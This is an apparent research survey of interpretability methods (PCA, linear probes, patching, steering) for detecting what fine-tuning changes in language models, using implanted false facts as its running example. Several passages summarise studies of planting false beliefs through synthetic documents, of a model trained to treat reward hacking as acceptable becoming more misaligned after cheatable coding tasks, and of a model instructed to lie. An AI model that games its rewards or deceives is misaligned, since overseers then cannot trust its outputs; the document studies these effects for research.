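A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model with the false temperature in its prompt will probably repeat it, but may retract it at the first objection. A probe may decode information that the model never uses. A principal component is directly relevant only to the second standard, and even then the researcher has to show that the component encodes the temperature and not just the topic.

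### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues tested several of these senses on the same facts. They compared three ways of giving a model a false fact: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

Some of the questions depended on the false fact without mentioning it. For example, an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompted and fine-tuned models usually reasoned from the false fact, but edited models usually did not.

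Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep to the fact when challenged. In one test, they instructed the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. For comparison, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, so direct questions alone cannot distinguish belief from pretence.

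Even a single model can give conflicting results. One model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. There may be no single answer to whether that model believes the law.

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. In both prompted and fine-tuned models, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted models had abandoned the implanted claims under pressure, so a model may not maintain a claim that a probe classifies as true.

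A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true from false, then tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones: all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it.

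This does not show that the model disbelieved the facts the probes caught. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a statement is, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probe may have detected how the documents were written, and a principal component could do the same.

Fine-tuning can also make a topic more salient whether or not the model believes the claim it was trained on. Slocum and colleagues asked models what false information they had recently learned. Models trained without the usual safeguards sometimes named the implanted topic, but they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. A component that represents "cakes" in a fine-tuned model could therefore reflect only salience.

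Other researchers have also found that a model can know a fact in one sense but not in another. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated an implanted belief when asked but often failed to use it in later tasks. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They then translated its middle-layer activations into tokens and counted words such as *false* and *wrong*. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but when the trained model did so, they appeared about as rarely as for a true fact. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the tag, and they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

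*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. Llama 3.3 70B was first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable and useful to developers. The model expressed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. It was then trained on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. This was unexpected, because a prompt with the same message stops such training from causing bad behaviour elsewhere.

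In a second experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did influence later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. Their main experiment concerned an attitude, so the result may not apply to oven temperatures. But the false baking temperature also has to override an old association, and a model that passes every test of belief may still hold the false temperature differently from a fact it learned in pre-training.

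### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

The fifth premise is especially doubtful when a researcher compares a base model with its chat version, because chat training changes much besides facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined four possible changes separately. They mainly used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B from before chat training, after chat training, and after supervised fine-tuning only.

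To study knowledge, Du and colleagues adapted causal tracing to pairs of statements such as *The city of Paris is in France* and *The city of Seattle is in France*. They copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far this moved the model towards answering *TRUE*. This gave them a map of which layers and tokens matter. In the Llama models, the maps from before and after chat training correlated at about 0.98 or higher, and they conclude that chat training hardly changes where a model stores facts. However, they set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes agreement somewhat easier to reach. The largest differences at single positions were still 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

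They also copied activations between models. Copying from the base model to the trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The trained models could therefore still use the old representations of facts, but had also developed new ones.

The researchers found a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes based on the base model's direction classified statements in the trained Llama models about as well as those models' own probes, differing by less than four percentage points.

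The direction for refusal changed much more. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, and removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse 8 per cent of harmless requests, and removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at *entropy neurons*, which adjust how strongly a model favours its top choice without changing the ranking of tokens. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, so they do not explain why chat models differ in confidence, and the cause is still unknown.

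| Property | What changed with chat training |
|---|---|
| Where facts are stored | Very little |
| How facts are represented | Old representations still work, but new ones appear |
| Direction for truthfulness | Very little |
| Direction for refusal | A lot |
| Confidence | It changes, but entropy neurons do not explain why |

If some of the test inputs are requests that only the chat model refuses, the leading component of the activation differences may simply represent refusal. The result for truthfulness suggests that a comparison can also miss a real difference in knowledge, because two models can have the same truth direction but disagree about which statements are true. For example, the statement that cakes bake at 450 °F might lie at the true end of that direction in one model and at the false end in the other. It is therefore better to compare the scores of individual statements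 than to compare only directions. Du and colleagues used simple facts that the base models probably already knew, so their results are better evidence of how models organise shared knowledge than of facts that only one model has learned.

### Finding the most prominent feature

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method meant to find knowledge in activations without labels. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in *Yes* and the other in *No*. It records an activation x⁺ for the first and x⁻ for the second, and centres the two groups separately to remove the constant effect of the last word. It then trains a probe p to give each pair confident probabilities that add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A simpler version subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and uses PC1 of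 the differences. This is the same calculation as PCA on the activation differences between two models, except that the differences are between two answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. For one question, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions food, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that detects mentions of food can therefore achieve as low a loss as one that detects truth.

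The proof does not show which probe will result from training, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added either *Banana* or *Shed* to each prompt at random, PC1 separated the prompts by which word they contained, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the unsupervised methods found her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

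PCA was not always misled. In another experiment, example answers showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers, but PCA still mostly found the right ones.

Alice's opinion survives the subtraction even though both texts in a pair contain it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the feature may record whether the last word matches the one Alice used. The words match in only one text of each pair, so the sign of the difference depends on what Alice said. The component would then represent a repeated word rather than an opinion. A label can therefore predict the scores perfectly and still be wrong about what the model represents.

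One reply is that a better method could use properties of knowledge beyond consistency under negation. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model that predicts human text needs to represent what many people believe, and those beliefs are consistent too. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also says that we should expect any yes-or-no variable to be consistent under negation.

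Others have tried to repair or replace the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) averages the two activations in each pair, groups the averages into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. This can remove a distraction like *Banana*, but only if it is prominent enough to form clusters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no probes and searches for a set of answers that are consistent according to the model. Its method scored 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0 per cent for CCS.

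The original problem remains in newer models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The exceptions combined the scores from 128 or 256 principal components, which suggests that information about correctness was present but not dominant. In mathematics problems, saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while changing a solution's grammatical tense usually lowered it by less than two.

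### A worked case: the square circle

These problems affect Amouhadi's comparison of fine-tuned models. Three principal components of the activations from seven prompts were enough to distinguish the base model, the adapter trained on tautologies and the adapter trained on a contradiction. The contradiction was that an invented object called Artifact Alpha is both a square and a circle. Amouhadi argues that learning it fractured the model's internal space and cut the model off from ideas that would resolve the contradiction, such as a cylinder.

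A constant offset can produce the same accuracy. Suppose the conditions have offsets of −10, 0 and 10 along one component, and the seven prompts add −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in every condition. If we hold out the last prompt, the averages of the other six are −10.5, −0.5 and 9.5. The held-out vectors lie at −7, 3 and 13, so each is closest to its own condition's average. The same is true whichever prompt we hold out, so a classifier that picks the nearest average is always right, even though fine-tuning has not changed how the model distinguishes any two prompts.

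It is also unsurprising that a few components are enough, since the averages of three groups span at most two dimensions, as with a classifier's labels. Amouhadi reports that the condition accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance in the PCA space, as we might expect if the offsets are large.

The adapters differ in many ways that could produce such offsets:

| | Tautologies | Contradiction |
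|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 950 | 110 |
| Subject | Logic and general definitions | One invented object |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Amount of training | 3 passes through the data | 50 steps |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | Not stated | Yes |

The tenfold difference in learning rate could explain the result on its own. Amouhadi also chose the number of components that gave the highest accuracy, so the 100 per cent accuracy is the best of several attempts. The five random seeds varied the model's answers, but each adapter comes from a single training run.

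The only sign of an interaction is that the base model and the contradiction adapter are more similar on one prompt. Amouhadi interprets this as a collapse at the point where the model should combine the two shapes. The prompt is a question about which single 3D object could have both square-like and circle-like properties, and it does not mention Artifact Alpha. An adapter trained only on sentences about Artifact Alpha may change the activations less when the name is absent. Testing a question about Artifact Alpha's colour and a version of the 3D question that includes the name would help distinguish the two explanations.

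The behavioural evidence is stronger, and it clearly shows that fine-tuning changed how this model answers questions about Artifact Alpha. In 500 answers each, the base model suggested something that combines the shapes, such as a cylinder, 45 times (9.0 per cent), and the contradiction adapter did so five times (1.0 per cent). The share of answers that chose just one shape rose from 3.6 to 30.8 per cent. Amouhadi also read 50 of the adapter's 136 unclassified answers to check for missed combinations and found one weak example. Even a pessimistic estimate put the adapter's total at about 19 combinations, well below the base model's 45.

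But this does not show that the model lost knowledge of geometry. Training gave it an answer about Artifact Alpha, so it was less likely to invent one. Its knowledge of cylinders may be suppressed or unaffected. Asking which solid looks round from above and square from the side, without naming Artifact Alpha, would test this. Amouhadi reports these rates only for the base model and the contradiction adapter, so the drop could also come from fine-tuning on short assertions of any kind. The very small p-values were calculated as if the answers were independent, but the answers all come from one adapter and seven types of prompt. The p-values are therefore weak evidence that another adapter trained the same way would behave similarly.

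Amouhadi acknowledges that the study's limitations include its use of one layer, one token position and one set of adapters. Amouhadi also notes that the activations do not prove a link to behaviour, and that the components were interpreted from the experimental conditions, not from independent labels. The base model, Amouhadi adds, may mention cylinders only because the word often appears near *square* and *circle* in its training text.

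### Controls for a claim about knowledge

Fine-tuning a *twin* can remedy many of these problems. A twin is another copy of the base model, trained with the same settings on documents that have the same format, length and topic but state a different fact. If one copy learns that cakes bake at 450 °F, the twin could learn 400 °F. Style and salience should then change similarly in both copies, and the difference between them should mostly concern the temperature.

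The 20 true facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted served a similar purpose. When they left those facts out of the probes' training data, the probes identified some of the false ones more easily, so part of the apparent signal probably came from implantation itself. A twin trained on a different false claim may be better still, because Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on a single false fact made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones. A twin trained on the correct 350 °F might not share that side effect.

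The next step is to remove the offset and check that the rest is consistent. Divide the prompts into two halves with different wording. In each half, average the activation differences for the cake prompts and subtract the average for the unrelated prompts. If the results are g₁ and g₂, calculate

T = g₁ · g₂

The offset cancels within each half. Quirks of wording should differ between the halves, so they tend to contribute little to T. A consistent effect points the same way in both halves and makes T positive. In the earlier example with four prompts, one half can be the two recipes and the other the two programs. The differences were (0, 4, 1) for the cake prompts and (0, 4, −1) for the others, so g₁ and g₂ are both (0, 0, 2), and T is 4.

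Adding paraphrases makes this test stricter, as long as all versions of a question stay in the same half. Otherwise the two halves share that question's quirks. T should exclude any prompts the researcher used to choose a layer or a number of components.

To find out how large T could be by chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels that mark prompts as cake-related or unrelated, recalculate T, and repeat this many times. Shuffling the model labels instead would test only whether the models differ at all, and a constant offset between them would be enough to pass. Amouhadi's permutation tests of the separation between conditions therefore cannot show that the difference is specific to the contradiction.

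Finally, the researcher should repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and treat each run as one observation, however many prompts it receives. Jose and Stastny did this with four runs in one condition and five in another. All four misalignment scores in the first condition were higher than all five in the second. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs per condition, the smallest possible probability is 1/20, and with one run per condition it is 1/2. A comparison of two fine-tuned models therefore can't show that the facts in the training data caused the difference.

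| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| A twin trained on a different fact | Style, topic or training settings |
| Removing offsets | A constant difference between the models |
| Paraphrases | The wording of particular prompts |
| Held-out prompts | A layer or component chosen because it happened to fit |
| Shuffled prompt labels | A chance pattern among the prompts |
| Several seeds | A quirk of one training run |

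A model that had learned to recognise 450 °F as a common false claim could also pass all of these tests. Its activations would differ consistently from the twin's on cake prompts in every run, but it would still tell people to bake at 350 °F.

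## Probes, interventions and questioning compared with components

To distinguish a model that recommends 450 °F from one that only recognises it as a common mistake, a researcher has to find out what a direction encodes, whether the model uses it and what the model then writes. The usual tools are linear probes, interventions and plain questions, respectively, and each can mislead differently.

### Variance and prediction

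A linear probe estimates the probability p that an input has some property from its activation x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The researcher labels a set of inputs, with y = 1 for those that have the property and y = 0 for the rest. A program then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher tests the probe on inputs that played no part in training. PCA instead maximises vᵀSv, the variance along a direction v of length 1. That formula contains no labels, and the probe's loss gives no credit for variance, so the two directions can be completely unrelated.

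Suppose a model computes these activations for four statements:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score on PC1 | w · x + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C | Yes | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Water boils at 60 °C | No | (4, −1) | 4 | −1 |
| Python lists start at index 0 | Yes | (−4, 1) | −4 | 1 |
| Python lists start at index 5 | No | (−4, −1) | −4 | −1 |

PC1 is (1, 0). It explains 94 per cent of the variance and separates the topics, but true and false statements have the same scores on it. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 classifies every statement correctly, and its direction is at right angles to PC1. If the topics were twice as far apart, PC1 would explain 98 per cent of the variance and the probe would not change.

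Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, discuss a kind of probe with an explicit formula, which makes the contrast clearer:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two labelled groups, and C is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which members of the same group differ widely, while PCA tends to rank those directions first. Suppose two equally large groups have averages that differ by (2, 2), and the variance within each group is 16 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2. The probe's weights are (0.125, 2), a direction within 4° of axis 2, while PC1 is within 4° of axis 1.

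### A difference that components miss

The clearest real example is the training-order study, *Fresh in memory*. The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people, each with a random string such as *sjdhf*, so that the model could not recognise anyone from pre-training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about half of these people, then on those about the other half. Afterwards they asked a new kind of question, such as what *sjdhf* means, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 13 of 16.

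The researchers trained a probe on 80 per cent of the names to distinguish those learned early from those learned late, and tested it on the other 20 per cent. A workshop version of the paper, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reports 90 per cent accuracy. When they trained a model on six groups of people in turn, probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90 per cent accuracy but were less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring groups.

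The principal components of the two-group model showed none of this. PC1 explained less than 7 per cent of the variance, and the first ten components together less than 30 per cent. On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the early and late names overlapped completely.

A short calculation shows how both results can be true. If the probe's scores for each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 90 per cent accuracy requires the two averages to be 2.56σ apart. That gap adds 1.64σ² to the variance along the probe's direction, raising it to 2.64σ². If σ² is the average variance per dimension across the model's 2,048 activation dimensions, the probe's direction accounts for about 0.13 per cent of the total variance.

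PCA did better once the researchers averaged the activations for each group, which required labels showing which names belonged together. In the six-group model, PC1 of the six averages explained 72 per cent of the variance among them, although the plane of PC1 and PC2 held only 1.13 per cent of the variance of the individual activations. Averaging over thousands of names had removed most of the differences between people.

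They also ruled out several simpler explanations. The probes' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without fine-tuning or mixed the groups from the start. Matching the early and late names on activation size and the model's confidence made little difference at most tokens. Even after 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, a newly trained probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63 per cent accuracy.

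The probe detects when the model learned about someone rather than what it learned. A probe that separates implanted facts from older ones could therefore be detecting only how recently the model learned them. This is another reason to train a twin model on a different fact at the same stage.

### A difference that both methods find

Components and probes agree when the labelled property also produces much of the variance. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave chat models questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer, and recorded the activation at the answer's last token. On a plot of the first two components, correct and incorrect answers separated clearly at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes reached an *AUC* of about 0.91 in both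 models. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The even split between correct and incorrect answers favours PCA, as it did in Hong and colleagues' experiment. The comparison also lacks a classifier that uses only the text, so some of the separation may come from how people word wrong answers.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much a text-only baseline matters. Probes trained to detect harmful requests had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on a set of prompts in which safe requests also contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A text-only classifier, which counts strings of letters, reached 0.73. On prompts from another source, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier 0.64, so in one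 model the probe was barely better than the classifier.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained new probes to predict it. Because the tags follow no rule of language, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

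| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was only slightly more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. A small difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models could likewise mean that one makes individual words easier to recognise.

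*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this kind of control because *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag in the control task. It argues that this makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and argues that this avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, which shows whether a probe detects anything else.

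A probe can score well on implanted facts by memorising their subjects. If paraphrases of one claim about cakes appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn that *cake* goes with *false*. Slocum and colleagues avoided this by leaving the whole fact out of the training set.

Two accurate probes can also detect different things. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes on posts from either Twitter or Reddit to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones. Probes trained on one site had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but the directions from the two sites had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. When both probes ranked the same posts, the overlap between their top fifths (posts in both lists divided by posts in either) was often below 0.2. An overlap of 0.2 means that a third of the posts in each list are also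 in the other, compared with a fifth for random lists of the same size.

The highest-ranked posts suggest why. The Reddit probe ranked long arguments built around rhetorical questions highest, while the Twitter probe's top posts were short, abrupt questions such as *Wait, what?* Labelling a direction "rhetorical" would hide this difference, just as labelling one "knows about baking" could hide whether it encodes a temperature or a style of recipe. Reading the inputs at both ends of the ranking is therefore as important for a probe as for a component.

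### Testing one model's probe on another

When two models share a base, a researcher can train a probe on one and apply it unchanged to the other. Tsatsos did this with four base models and two successors of each, one trained on another model's reasoning and one trained for chat. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base and successor, but the transferred probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, a rotation of 34° was enough to change how PC3 would be labelled, so a probe can keep working after a rotation large enough to make two components look different.

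A probe detects only movement along w, so rotation into directions at right angles to w does not change its scores. Directions based on unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with *How*, generally turned by similar amounts, so the angle is poor evidence that fine-tuning changed how a model represents harm in particular.

A constant offset o between the models has a different effect:

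w · (x + o) + b = (w · x + b) + w · o

Every score changes by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same, but a fixed threshold now classifies some inputs differently. The original probes raised false alarms on 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous in the base models, and on 38 to 68 per cent in the models trained on reasoning. A new threshold may therefore be enough to correct a fall in accuracy after transfer.

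To interpret a failure, the researcher also needs to train a new probe on model B:

| A's probe on B | B's own probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | B encodes the property in a similar direction |
| Fails | Works | B encodes the property differently |
| Fails | Fails | B does not encode it linearly at this layer and token |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too little or unsuitable training data |

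How well probes transfer also depends on the token position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts. At the text's tokens, probes transferred with little loss at every depth. At the last token of the prompt, the loss grew with depth and was largest in the upper third of the network, although new probes trained there could still detect authorship. Failure to transfer is therefore least surprising in a late layer at the last token, and it is the weakest evidence there that a model has lost information.

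Moving a probe between two unrelated models requires mapping one model's activation coordinates to the other's. Alpman and Altun ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and found the rotation that best aligned their activations. After this alignment, probes for most properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their above-chance AUC. Probes that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user transferred less well, with AUC falling from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. This is partly because the models gave in to the user on different prompts, so a probe trained to predict one model's behaviour can fail on another even if both encode the prompt in the same way.

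For knowledge, the most useful version applies a truth probe to individual statements. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains one on 1,600 statements in an unmodified model and then applies the same probe to fine-tuned versions. The change in a statement's score is

w · x(B, i) − w · x(A, i) = w · [x(B, i) − x(A, i)]

A probe can be used to project the activation difference onto a labelled direction, whereas PCA looks for unlabelled directions. Subtracting the average change over all statements removes the shared offset. The researcher can then check whether *Cakes bake at 450 °F* moved towards *true* and the same sentence with 350 °F moved towards *false*.

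### Information that a model does not use

Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Laubrock also tested negated statements about which country a city is in. In Apertus 1.5 8B, probes separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly both before and after supervised fine-tuning. But the base model's own answers were worse than chance, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.27, while the fine-tuned model's were perfect. Comparing only the probes' accuracy would miss this change.

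Interventions test for use by changing the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the variation along a direction v by setting every score to its average:

x′ = x − [(x − μ) · v] v

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αv. Patching copies an activation from one run or model into another. To test a single component, the researcher can copy only B's position along it:

x′(A, i) = x(A, i) + [(x(B, i) − x(A, i)) · v] v

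If the intervention makes model A answer 450 °F, the component carries a difference that affects the answer. The test is weak evidence at the final layer, because adding any direction that favours *450* over *350* in the unembedding matrix will raise the relative score of *450*, even if the model does not use that direction. Intervening at an earlier layer is therefore better.

Laubrock patched whole activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 16 activations into the base model completely repaired its answers when the activations came from the tokens after the statement, but had no effect when they came from the statement itself. In OLMo 2, activations copied from the statement at layer 12 produced 82 per cent of the improvement. The change can therefore occur in different places in models that learned to do the same thing.

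A successful patch does not show which computation produced the difference, because the copied activation includes everything the model gathered in earlier layers. Mixtures of two models can also behave unlike either of them. When Laubrock put the first eight layers of fine-tuned Apertus under the base model's upper layers, the combined model was clearly worse at judging authorship than both original models.

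In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to lie about factual statements and split its activations into sparse autoencoder features. Removing 16 features that both influenced the answer and aligned with a truth probe flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that aligned only with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing 16 random features as a control flipped 1 per cent. On held-out statements, where larger sets were removed, the figures were 12, 8.5 and 1 per cent, a smaller gap between the first two groups. The researchers also checked that the model still gave valid answers. It kept answering *True* or *False* throughout, so the flips did not come from broken output.

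In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from *True* to *False* and only 4 from *False* to *True*. The answers did not become more accurate, so removing the features did not make the model honest. An intervention on a "baking temperature" component could similarly raise the score of *450* in every context, so the researcher should also test it on questions about baking other foods and on arithmetic.

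Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. A model may recover the fact from other tokens or directions, or the change may have been too small. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) notes that the effects of steering vary between prompts and with the kind of input. Reporting results for each prompt and for a range of steering strengths is therefore better than giving only one average.

### Comparing what the models write

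The baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares only what the two models write. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then group similar differences and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B gives more dangerous advice".

A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the behaviour it describes appears more in one model than in the other. Its *accuracy* is the share of those cases in which it is right about which model shows the behaviour more. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, a hypothesis about harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The method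 also detected that the fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

It failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts called for answers that would reveal this assumption, and the model's outputs never stated it. A false baking temperature would probably go undetected for the same reason, and PCA on these prompts would probably miss it too.

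Once the researcher suspects a particular fact, the next-token probabilities reveal more than written answers do. For a prompt that ends just before the temperature, the difference between the models is

D = log[p_B(450) / p_B(350)] − log[p_A(450) / p_A(350)]

Suppose A gives *350* a probability of 90 per cent and *450* a probability of 1 per cent, while B gives them 60 and 30 per cent. Both would normally write 350, but D is 3.8, so the odds of *450* against *350* are 45 times higher in B. Similarly, in 23 of 36 combinations of model version and set of texts in Laubrock's results, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, although the probabilities still differed from text to text.

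### An order of work

For two fine-tuned copies of one base model, it makes sense to start with the cheapest test that could answer the question:

1. Compare the models' answers on a broad set of prompts. If there is already a suspected fact, ask about it in several ways and calculate D.
2. If the answers reveal nothing, use the average activation difference or the largest logit increases to look for a topic.
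3. Write prompts about that topic, with closely matched prompts that should not involve the new fact. Set half of them aside.
4. Run PCA on the centred activation differences at every layer, using the other half.
5. Read the prompts at both ends of each leading component and write down what it might encode. Label new prompts accordingly, train a probe, and compare it with a text-only classifier and a control task.
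6. Patch the component from one model into the other before the final layer, with random directions of the same size for comparison.
7. Return to the prompts set aside in step 3 and check whether the models' answers differ as the hypothesis predicts.

PCA is most useful in step 4, when the researcher knows roughly where to look but cannot yet label what changed. It needs no training, takes seconds on a few hundred prompts and can show whether the change lies in one direction or many. It also exposes mistakes in the data, such as a stray first token or two mixed prompt templates, because these often dominate PC1.

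PCA can also help in step 5, because a probe with 4,096 weights trained on only 200 labelled prompts can fit almost any labels. Yao and colleagues reduced their activations to 64 components, and the AUC of their simplest probes changed by less than one percentage point. The same reduction might discard a weak signal, like the order of training in *Fresh in memory*, so it is worth training a second, strongly regularised probe on the full activations.
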